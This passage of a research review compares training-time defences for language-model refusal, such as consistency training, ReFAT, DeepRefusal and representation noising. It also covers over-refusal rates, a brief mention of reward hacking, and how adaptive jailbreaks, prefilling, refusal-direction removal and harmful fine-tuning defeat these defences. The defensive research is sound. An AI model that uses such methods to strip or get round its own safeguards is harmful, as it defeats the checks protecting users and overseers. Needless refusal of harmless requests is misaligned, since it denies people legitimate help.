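| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 73.3% / 74.0% | 88.8% / 72.4% / 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 80.1% / 79.5% | 76.4% / 56.3% / 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 86.7% / 89.2% | 67.8% / 52.2% / 2.9% |

Activation training and output training performed about equally on sycophancy for the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, activation training made almost no difference, while output training helped a little.

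Supervising outputs worked better against jailbreaks than supervising activations in every model tested. For Gemini, Irpan and colleagues also averaged the results over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, and tried training with both losses together.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 93.8% |
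| Activation training | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output training | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output training stopped most of the jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The size of that increase is uncertain because the harmless sets contained only 191 prompts. It also depended partly on the training settings, since some runs with output training stopped fewer jailbreaks but kept more helpfulness. Activation training did not reduce jailbreaks much at any setting tested. DPO, which also trains on outputs, scored close to output consistency training, at 5.8% on jailbreaks and 73.8% on harmless requests.

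The answers differed in style too. In one jailbreak, the user asked Gemini to play a cocky expert and explain how to extract a drug precursor. The model refused outright after output training, whereas after activation training it stayed in character and warned about the dangers but gave no instructions.

### Why one loss does not stand in for the other

Matching hidden states and matching answers had different effects when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy and tracked both losses. Output training increased the distance between the hidden states for clean and wrapped prompts, and activation training barely lowered the output loss.

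The first result is unsurprising, because many different hidden states can lead to the same answer. The second is easier to understand with a little geometry. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a wrapped hidden state and its clean target, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction. Then

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = (\hat r^{\top}\delta)^2 + \lVert \delta - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}\delta \rVert^2 .$$

If only 1% of the squared distance lies along $\hat r$, activation training can remove 99% of its loss while the refusal signal stays as weak as the jailbreak made it. Output training can restore that signal without changing anything else.

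*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the loss comparison and added two more internal targets, feed-forward activations and attention patterns. Training on any internal target lowered the losses for the others, but output training mostly lowered only its own loss. The average change in hidden states from output training was also unrelated to the change from the other three methods, and partly opposed to it in deeper layers.

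That last finding is weaker than it looks because output training in this study had not reduced Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy on the same kind of question. The comparison therefore shows how three successful methods differ from an unsuccessful one.

#### Does every layer need the loss?

On Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues updated only the weights in the second half of the layers. The model then avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time instead of 64.0%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 58.6% to 60.0%. The combined score fell from 0.612 to 0.600. They conclude that sycophancy doesn't arise only in later layers, but the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, and the experiment used one small model.

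The ablation also restricted which weights could change, not where the loss applied. Gautam and colleagues varied which layers had a loss. They measured how much more often Gemma 3 4B chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. With the feed-forward target, this figure fell from 0.532 before training to 0.070 with a loss on all layers, 0.092 with a loss on only the last half, and 0.108 with a loss on only the last quarter. With the attention target, applying the loss to only the last quarter worked at least as well as applying it to all layers.

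A loss on the last quarter of the layers still trains the attention weights in earlier layers, so the two studies don't conflict. Together they suggest that early layers should be free to change, but that giving each one its own loss adds little.

### The ranking reverses under adaptive attack

Irpan and colleagues tested the models with fixed jailbreaks, some of which had appeared in training, and did not try attacks adapted to the finished models. They also switched off Gemini's reasoning and counted refusals without grading the quality of the answers.

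*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested both methods on five reasoning models. Each model trained on about 100 pairs of a harmful request and a jailbreak that rewrote it. To keep it useful, each model also trained on 100 ordinary instructions. Because the rewrites and the original requests ended in different words, the activation loss covered only about six formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

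The attacker was a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. It had 40 attempts per request and could read the defended model's earlier replies in the same session. One harmful answer counted as a success.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Activation training | Output training | Change in MMLU: activation / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
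| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 / −2.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | −5.3 / −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | −3.5 / −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | −2.7 / −0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | −5.8 / −2.4 |

Activation training was at least as good as output training on every model and much better on four, although it reduced general knowledge more each time. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, which was the main drawback of output training on Gemini. So part of activation training's advantage could come from models refusing more requests of all kinds.

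Fixed attacks on Phi-4-reasoning succeeded 0% of the time after output training and 1% after activation training, so the 15% appeared only once the attacker adapted. In a related experiment on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process, the better training method depended on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive. On one fixed benchmark, attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. Under adaptive attack, the figures were 57.4% and 37.0%.

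Shah and colleagues suspected that output training makes refusal depend on a safe chain of thought, because its targets include the model's full reasoning. They replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model concluded that it should comply. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training lost their protection. Qwen3-8B with activation training also refused all 82 requests when the researchers added the first sentence of a harmful answer. So a loss computed only on the prompt can extend protection to later tokens of the answer.

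### Explaining the disagreement

#### Loss weight and tuning

Irpan and colleagues multiplied the activation loss by $10^{-4}$, because even small gradients on hidden states can change behaviour a great deal. They suspect that when they combined the losses, the output gradient overwhelmed the activation gradient. If so, that would explain why the combined model was almost identical to the one trained only on outputs, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether the two losses could complement each other. Gautam and colleagues found no benefit from combining methods against sycophancy, but those runs combined only internal targets. Against prefilling, they did add the feed-forward loss to output training, but output training alone had already removed the attack's effect, so the test could not show a further benefit.

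The small weight probably doesn't explain why training on activations alone gave weak results. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so when there is only one loss, multiplying it by a constant barely changes the updates unless the gradients become extremely small.

Differences in tuning are a more plausible explanation. Shah and colleagues adjusted the size of the trainable adapters for each model under activation training and ran it for up to 70 passes through the data. For output training, they used largely the same settings throughout, and most of the checkpoints they chose came after four to six passes. The 2026 comparison may therefore favour activation training, which may have been undertrained in the 2025 comparison.

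#### Matching only the final tokens

Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues applied the activation loss at every token position, so they restricted it to the shared ending. A jailbreak that adds text at the end of the prompt therefore leaves few shared tokens to match. But Shah and colleagues got strong protection from about six tokens, so a short ending doesn't by itself make the method fail.

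A longer ending might even be a disadvantage. If it includes the request, the loss averages over many tokens that have little to do with the decision to refuse. Neither study varied the number of tokens, so this is a guess.

For some attacks, the shared tokens provide no training signal. In a prefilling attack, the added text comes after the prompt, and a transformer's earlier tokens can't attend to later ones. The prompt's hidden states are therefore identical with and without the attack, so the loss is zero from the start. Gautam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of prefilling. The attack raised compliance by 52 percentage points before training and by 50 after activation training, but did not raise it after output training. Shah and colleagues found resistance to replaced reasoning, but it came from training on jailbreaks in the prompt, where the loss was not zero.

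#### A target that copies existing behaviour

Both methods train the model to copy what it does on the clean prompt, which limits what either can achieve but can't explain the gap between them. If a model answers a plainly harmful request, it would learn to answer the jailbroken versions too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Consistency training generally suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it amplified sycophancy.

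Even when the clean behaviour is good, the model may learn to ignore only the kind of text in the training pairs. In Gautam and colleagues' study, activation training cut Gemma 3 27B's tendency to follow a suggested wrong answer from 0.451 to about zero, while output training only reduced it to 0.413. But on a different sycophancy test, where 0.50 means no sycophancy, the average score over five models fell only from 0.90 to about 0.80 with either method. The study can't settle the dispute about jailbreaks, because one table lists jailbreak results for activation training and another marks that test as not run.

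### What the model copies from the clean prompt

The six formatting tokens that Shah and colleagues supervised lie at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had found that hidden states at the last of these tokens reflect whether a model will refuse, while hidden states at the end of the instruction show more clearly whether the request is harmful. Training activations at the formatting tokens may therefore copy a refusal signal more than a representation of harm. The model still has to recognise that the rewritten request calls for refusal, but the loss doesn't specify how.

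Shah and colleagues measured the average shift that training had caused at these tokens in Qwen3-8B. They scaled this shift to length one, multiplied it to set the strength of the change, and added or subtracted the result at later layers.

| Strength | Original model refuses jailbreaks (added) | Trained model refuses jailbreaks (subtracted) | Original model refuses harmless prompts (added) |
|---|---|---|---|
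| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

Adding the direction at moderate strength made the original model refuse many jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so the direction doesn't simply cause indiscriminate refusal. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, but at full strength the original model also refused 56.1% of harmless prompts. Results on the other three models were partial.

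The defence that survived 40 adaptive attempts per request on Qwen3-8B therefore depends on a direction that anyone with the model's weights could compute and subtract. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers who optimise against the weights or fine-tune the model further.

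## Does training a model with its refusal signal disabled build a second line of defence?

Activation consistency training gave Qwen3-8B a defence that Shah and colleagues could undo by subtracting one direction. One way to avoid this weakness is to disrupt the refusal signal during training while still requiring a refusal, so that the model has to learn another way to refuse. The results so far are mixed. After training with a method called DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B kept refusing even when the method's developers recomputed a refusal direction from the trained model and removed it. In Llama-2-7B, however, refusal had partly moved to a new direction, which an attacker could also remove.

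### Attacking hidden states during training

A label loss specifies what a hidden state should contain. Latent adversarial training leaves that open and specifies only how the model should answer under attack. Let $f$ be the layers up to a chosen point, $g$ the layers above it, and $\ell$ the loss on a safe answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\ y_i\big).$$

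The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the disturbance $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss the most. The outer step holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the safe answer. A targeted version chooses $\delta$ to make a particular harmful answer likely.

Because the loss is applied at the output, it also trains the layers above the disturbance, which a label loss applied at the disturbed layer would not. Those layers have to produce a refusal from whatever the disturbance left intact. That might be a fuller representation of the request, or just another surface cue that lies in a different direction.

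### ReFAT: a cheap substitute for the inner search

The inner search needs several extra passes through the model for every training step, which makes it slow. ReFAT, the method Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, removes the refusal direction instead. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak all shift hidden states roughly opposite to this direction. When they reset the hidden states' component along the direction to its average value for plain harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

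They also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible disturbance. In the last few layers, the refusal direction lowered the model's preference for refusing more than nearly all of 99 random vectors did. The comparison is weak because a random vector in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along any direction that matters.

Every four training steps, ReFAT samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer as the difference between their average last-token hidden states. For about half of the harmful requests, it removes this direction from roughly the last three-quarters of the layers and trains the model to refuse anyway. It never removes the direction on harmless requests. The training data are 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary ones and 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous. After training, the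 model runs normally.

| Llama-3-8B | Optimised suffix | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Harmless but alarming prompts answered | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 65.2% |

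ReFAT had little effect on usefulness and needed about a tenth as many passes through the model as latent adversarial training. The two methods defended about equally well against jailbreak prompts. ReFAT's clearest advantage was against attacks that remove the refusal direction, which is the attack it trains on. Some optimised suffixes still worked by pushing the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because the instructions used to compute the direction were too uniform.

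*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's published figures, so it left ReFAT out of its comparison.

### DeepRefusal: random removal and harmful prefixes

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computed one refusal direction before training and kept it fixed, because a direction recomputed during training was unstable. They selected it as Arditi and colleagues had. Their method, DeepRefusal, then removes it at random places:

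$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat r\, \hat r^{\top} h_{l,t}, \qquad Q_l,\ M_{l,t} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p).$$

$Q_l$ determines whether layer $l$ is affected at all, and $M_{l,t}$ determines whether token $t$ is affected at that layer. Each equals 1 with probability $p$, which is set to 0.5, so removal happens at about a quarter of all layer-token combinations. The method makes separate draws for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

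Randomly removing the refusal signal during training lets the model lower its loss simply by rewriting the signal in a later layer, without finding any new evidence of harm. A component removed from the residual stream at layer 10, for example, is absent only until a later layer writes it again.

DeepRefusal also trains on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of this training separately on Llama-3-8B.

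| Attack success | Coding task | Optimised suffix | Prefilling | Own refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.1% | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Harmful prefixes only | 46.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal only | 5.2% | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each kind of training protects mainly against the attack it imitates. A model trained to refuse without its usual refusal direction may still continue a harmful answer already begun, and one trained to stop midway through such an answer may still depend on that direction. Successful attacks with optimised suffixes became rare only when training combined the two methods. Each suffix figure comes from 100 requests, and the effect of combining the methods is large enough to be credible at that sample size.

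The protection varied by model. On Mistral-7B, the coding attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, compared with 15.4% after representation rerouting.

#### A variant closer to ReFAT

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. An attack that removed the trained model's own refusal direction still succeeded 75.8% of the time, far above the 10.4% published for ReFAT. Part of the difference comes from the attack, which succeeded on the original Llama-3 92.5% of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests but only 53.3% of the time in Yu and colleagues' tests.

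The variant may also have had other problems. Prefilling succeeded against it 76.2% of the time, even though recovery examples alone had reduced that rate to 3.0%. The variant was therefore not a fair test of ReFAT.

#### What DeepRefusal costs

On Llama-3, the general knowledge score stayed at about 64%, school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and conversation fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Xie and colleagues report a much larger loss for circuit breakers, with 58.82% on knowledge and 42.84% on mathematics, but these scores look like a copying error because they are identical to the ones listed for circuit breakers on Mistral. Simko and colleagues found no loss in mathematics for circuit breakers on Llama-3.

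Over-refusal is a bigger drawback. Llama-3 trained with DeepRefusal refused 29.0% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 16.5% with circuit breakers. The re-test in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used 50 such prompts on five models. The original models answered 92.4% of them on average, compared with 59.6% after DeepRefusal and 61.2% after targeted latent adversarial training. Both methods kept the average success rate of six jailbreaks below 4%, but evidently did so partly by making the models refuse more in general.

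### Did refusal become redundant, or did it move?

If training moves the refusal signal from one direction to another, an attack that removes the old direction will fail, but one that recomputes the direction from the trained model and removes that will work. Xie and colleagues ran both attacks on Llama-3 while varying the removal probability.

| Removal probability $p$ | Attack success, original model's direction | Attack success, recomputed direction | Harmless but alarming prompts refused |
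|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, the refusal signal has moved, so the model no longer needs the old direction to refuse. An attacker who computes the new direction still succeeds almost as often as before. At 0.5, disabling either direction doesn't stop refusal. Attacks that constructed the direction in three other ways succeeded at most 1.3% of the time.

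On Llama-2, even 0.5 did not fully prevent relocation. The attack succeeded 0.0% of the time with the original direction and 36.9% of the time with the recomputed one. A developer who tested only the original direction would have concluded that both models were safe.

#### A recomputed direction can also miss

Circuit breakers show the opposite pattern on Llama-3. Removing the recomputed refusal direction succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 48.0% for removing the original model's direction. Rerouting disrupts the hidden states on harmful text, so averaging those states may no longer yield a useful refusal direction, even though the original direction still works.

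*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in Llama-2-7B. The paper compared the standard chat model with two adversarially trained versions, one trained with disturbances to its input vectors and the other with disturbances at layer 4. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after its refusal signal was removed.

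| Model | Its own direction | The chat model's direction | The layer-4 model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Disturbed at the input | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Disturbed at layer 4 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The layer-4 model was the weakest of the three when each was attacked with its own refusal direction. But an attacker can choose any direction, and the layer-4 model did slightly better than the others against the most effective one in the table, keeping 16.9% of its refusals. The input-trained model seemed robust mainly because its own direction made a poor attack. All three models lost most of their refusals under the most effective direction, so neither form of adversarial training had built a working backup.

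Latent adversarial training made refusal easier to target. Abbas and colleagues measured how the difference between harmful and harmless hidden states varied across pairs of prompts. Two directions accounted for about 74% of this variation in the layer-4 model, compared with 54% in the chat model. In all three models, the refusal direction was still most effective when computed at layer 14, so training had not moved the signal to a different depth. They studied only one base model, but on Llama-3, Xie and colleagues found that attacks that removed the recomputed direction succeeded 91.0% of the time after targeted latent adversarial training.

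Trying more directions can make the attack even stronger. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites success rates of 79% to 98% against other training-time defences on Llama-3.1-8B when attackers kept the best of 96 attempts.

#### Removing every direction found so far

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tries to prevent relocation directly. Each of ten training rounds finds a new refusal direction, adds it to a list, and trains the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the removal is

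$$h' = h - Q Q^{\top} h.$$

On Llama-3, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success from 0% to 1%. In a control experiment, training removed only the newest direction in each round. Removing all ten from the resulting model raised attack success to 97%, although several of them could trigger refusal when added on their own. A model can therefore have many directions that trigger refusal and still have no backup when they are removed.

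The last training round also removed all ten directions. The 1% result therefore shows that the training generalised to new prompts, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if an eleventh direction were removed. The finished model's hidden states had almost no component along the last five directions. Its developers suspect that refusal had come to depend partly on nonlinear features that a single direction doesn't capture.

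Models trained with this method refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained with DeepRefusal. They answered an average of 79.6% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, well below the original models' 92.4%. The paper's headline compliance rate of 88.5% is higher because that average also includes ordinary instructions.

### Training against several disturbances at once

Removing a refusal direction tends to produce one kind of failure, in which the model complies. Real jailbreaks also use code, role play and other languages. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train against 64 disturbances at a time.

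Their inner step adds a vector $v_k$ to every token's hidden state at layer 10 and measures the average change $c_k$ at layer 20 over a batch of harmful prompts. It then adjusts all 64 vectors, each of length one before scaling, to maximise

$$\lVert C \rVert_{*}, \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}].$$

This is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is large when the changes are strong and point in different directions. For example, two changes of length 1 give about 1.41 if they are parallel and 2 if they are perpendicular. A change must also be similar across prompts to contribute much to the norm, because otherwise it averages out.

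The objective contains no target harmful answer, so the disturbances could have produced any strong change in behaviour. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to 67% over ten inner steps. Some vectors made the model write its answers as code, and others made it role-play or answer in a different language.

The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests under these disturbances. On harmless requests, it trains the disturbed model to match the original model's next-token probabilities. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score over seven attacks (lower is safer), then the share of harmless but alarming prompts refused.

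| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 / 18.1% | 6.7 / 32.3% | 11.9 / 3.9% |
| Target-free | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

The target-free method had the lowest average score on all three models, and on two of them it over-refused the least of these defences. Much of its lead comes from an attack that hides the request in code. On Llama-3, this attack accounts for about 60% of its lead over DeepRefusal. The original model scored 22.3 on the attack, DeepRefusal 19.1 and the target-free model 8.3. Some of the learned disturbances had already produced answers written as code, so the lower score probably comes more from training that covered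 such answers than from a general ability to recognise harm.

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 vectors worked as well as using all 512, and both beat a single targeted disturbance. They didn't test 64 similar vectors, so the benefit could come partly from using more than one vector. They tested jailbreak prompts, over-refusal and usefulness, but didn't test removing a recomputed direction, so the refusals may still depend on a single direction.

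### Spreading refusal out is not enough

Ordinary post-training, which doesn't disturb the refusal signal, also changes how a model computes refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of three base models. One learned to imitate safe answers, another to imitate safe answers preceded by written reasoning, and the third to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, using a method called ORPO. In all three base models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning.

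They then copied the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward networks between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which affected refusal. The results for Gemma-2-9B are a warning about redundancy.

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Components that affect refusal | Attack success (WildJailbreak) | Harmless but alarming prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Evenly spread | 44.2% | 36.0% |
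| Imitation with reasoning | Uneven, mostly feed-forward | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | Evenly spread | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Imitation and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over many components, but only ORPO made the model resistant to these jailbreaks. In the imitation-trained model, steering a single attention head barely changed attack success, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the other components compensating. Refusal that is spread evenly can survive the loss of one component but still depend on an input cue that a jailbreak removes.

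The comparison doesn't fully isolate the training method, because ORPO needed pairs of answers and so used a different dataset. The study also didn't include adversarial training. It does show that counting the components involved in refusal can't substitute for testing what information they respond to.

### Separating a second recogniser from a second trigger

Resistance to direction removal is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model recognises harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more directions and make removal attacks less effective. The varied openings give the model no new information about which requests are harmful.

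A model that refuses by default can also have a low attack success rate after the refusal direction is removed. At $p = 1$, DeepRefusal withstood every removal attack in the sweep and refused 49.5% of the harmless but alarming prompts. If a model refuses by default and hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, removing the direction that separates them will not make it comply.

Models trained with ReFAT or the ten-round method could also learn a shortcut, refusing whenever their hidden states have been altered. Both methods remove directions only on harmful requests, so a missing component predicts that the right answer is a refusal. When Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT, they set the component to its average over harmless requests, not to zero, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. DeepRefusal and the target-free method also disturb harmless examples,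 so their models can't rely on the disturbance alone to decide when to refuse.

Measuring the refusal gap while the signal is disabled would best separate these possibilities. Researchers would remove the most effective direction they can find, whether from the original model, the trained one or another model, and recompute it until further removal stops helping. They would then compare refusals on harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and similar wording. If training had relocated the direction, the model would lose its refusals. If the model was refusing by default, the gap would be near zero. If the gap remained, the model would have to be using other information to tell the requests apart.

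That information could still be a cue the paired requests failed to control for, so the prompts should include rewordings absent from training. Appending Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm would add a check that doesn't depend on refusal. If the model still refused correctly after training but could no longer answer the question, it would have kept a trigger for refusal but lost access to the judgement behind it. Llama-3 with DeepRefusal at $p = 0.5$ is a good first candidate because it withstood attacks using both the original and the recomputed direction and still answered most of the harmless but alarming prompts.

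## Does removing harmful information from all layers withstand fine-tuning?

A model that keeps refusing after its refusal direction is removed can still become unsafe through fine-tuning. Representation noising (RepNoise) tries to prevent this by erasing the information needed to write harmful answers from every layer. In its developers' tests, the defence withstood fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but only if RepNoise had been free to change the model's early layers. Independent researchers later broke the defence by slightly changing the attack, and even by fine-tuning on harmless data.

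### How representation noising works

Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the released weights on harmful questions and answers, and that the developer can't intervene after release. Beforehand, the developer trains the model on harmful questions that each come with a harmful answer and a safe one. Let $a_l$ be the output of layer $l$'s feed-forward network on the harmful answer $y$, $g$ the output head and $n$ random Gaussian noise. The loss is

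$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{MMD}(a_l, n) - \beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g(a_l), y)\Big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the usual next-token loss on safe answers, which preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The $\beta$ term, called gradient ascent, rewards the model for predicting the harmful answer badly, and the logarithm keeps it from dominating the total. The $\alpha$ term pushes harmful activations towards noise. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how differently two sets of vectors are distributed. With a function $k$ that is large for nearby vectors and small for distant ones,

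$$\text{MMD}^2(a, n) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a, a') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a, n) + \mathbb{E}\,k(n, n').$$

This is zero when the activations are distributed exactly like the noise.

RepNoise applies both of its loss terms for harmful data at every layer, so it is a form of deep supervision aimed at erasure. Rosati and colleagues read each feed-forward output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, because the sum is too similar to the previous layer's. They also exclude the question's tokens so that the model can still understand a harmful request and refuse it.

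The aim is to cause information collapse on purpose, but only for harmful text. In theory, if a model's activations are pure noise, independent of the text, they carry no information about it. In practice, the noise loss only compares a collection of activations with a collection of noise vectors. The collection could look like noise even if each harmful text had its own distinct activations, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

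For comparison, Rosati and colleagues trained a model with an output-only adversarial loss, which keeps the safe-answer and ascent terms but applies the ascent only after the last layer. This model's weights differed from those of a harmfully fine-tuned model mainly in the last layers. When the researchers applied the output head to each layer, harmful answers became less likely mostly near the end of the network. RepNoise spread both the weight differences and the drop in likelihood much more evenly across the layers.

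### The main experiment

The attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset, at three learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. A classifier then rated the model's answers to unseen harmful questions. The harmfulness score is the average probability the classifier gave to the label "harmful".

| Defence | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
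|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Output-only adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

More refusal training gave no protection. The output-only loss helped only against the weakest attack, while RepNoise withstood every attack. RepNoise barely affected general knowledge (MMLU fell from 0.46 to 0.45), and the defended model learned harmless new tasks as well as the original model did.

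In this experiment the defence was trained on the same examples that the attacker used. It still worked when Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm out of its training and attacked with those, as the score stayed at or below 0.14. But the withheld categories also came from BeaverTails, so the attacker's data closely resembled the defender's.

### Which layers have to change?

The most direct evidence about depth comes from repeating the defence with some layers frozen at their original weights. The attacker could still change every layer afterwards.

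| Layers frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Freezing twelve late layers barely weakened the protection, while freezing eleven early ones removed it entirely, so the location of the trainable layers matters more than their number. Against the weakest attack, the model with frozen early layers did worse than one with no defence. Freezing the early layers probably failed because the hidden states leaving layer 10 were still identical to the original model's. Any harmful information in them was intact, so the attacker only had to teach the later layers to use it again.

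The middle layers mattered too, but only against stronger attacks. A test with 1,000 examples at the lowest rate would have missed this.

Freezing the last layer alone gave a score of 0.67 against 10,000 examples, yet freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. This discrepancy may arise because RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed and to its settings. Under the strongest attack, two of three random seeds gave scores of 0.75 and 0.77, about the same as with no defence. Doubling the defence's own learning rate had the same effect.

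The result for the early layers is harder to attribute to chance. With 1,000 examples and the middle learning rate, all three seeds scored 0.12 or lower when all layers were trained, compared with 0.72 when the early layers were frozen. But Rosati and colleagues had tuned the settings for training all layers, and a partly frozen model might do better with settings tuned for it.

The freezing test also varies only which weights can change. Every run applied the losses at every layer, so the test can't show whether early layers need their own loss or only need to be trainable. The activation consistency experiments on sycophancy suggested that being trainable was enough.

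A separate ablation comes closer to answering this for RepNoise. Without the layer-by-layer version of the ascent term, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.44 under the weakest attack and from 0.12 to 0.65 under the strongest. This is some of the better evidence in the safety literature that losses at several depths can do something an output loss can't. The ablation has the same weakness as the freezing test, because its settings suited the full method. Removing the noise term made no difference against the weakest attack but raised the score to 0.71 against the strongest.

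### Where the defence fails

Rosati and colleagues themselves found several limits to the defence. When they fine-tuned the defended model on 10,000 examples at a learning rate about four times the highest in the main experiment, the score reached 0.74. It also reached 0.74 when they used only 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. Extending the defence with 230 other HEx-PHI examples lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.01, so the method can cover the new data, but only if the developer has similar examples in advance.

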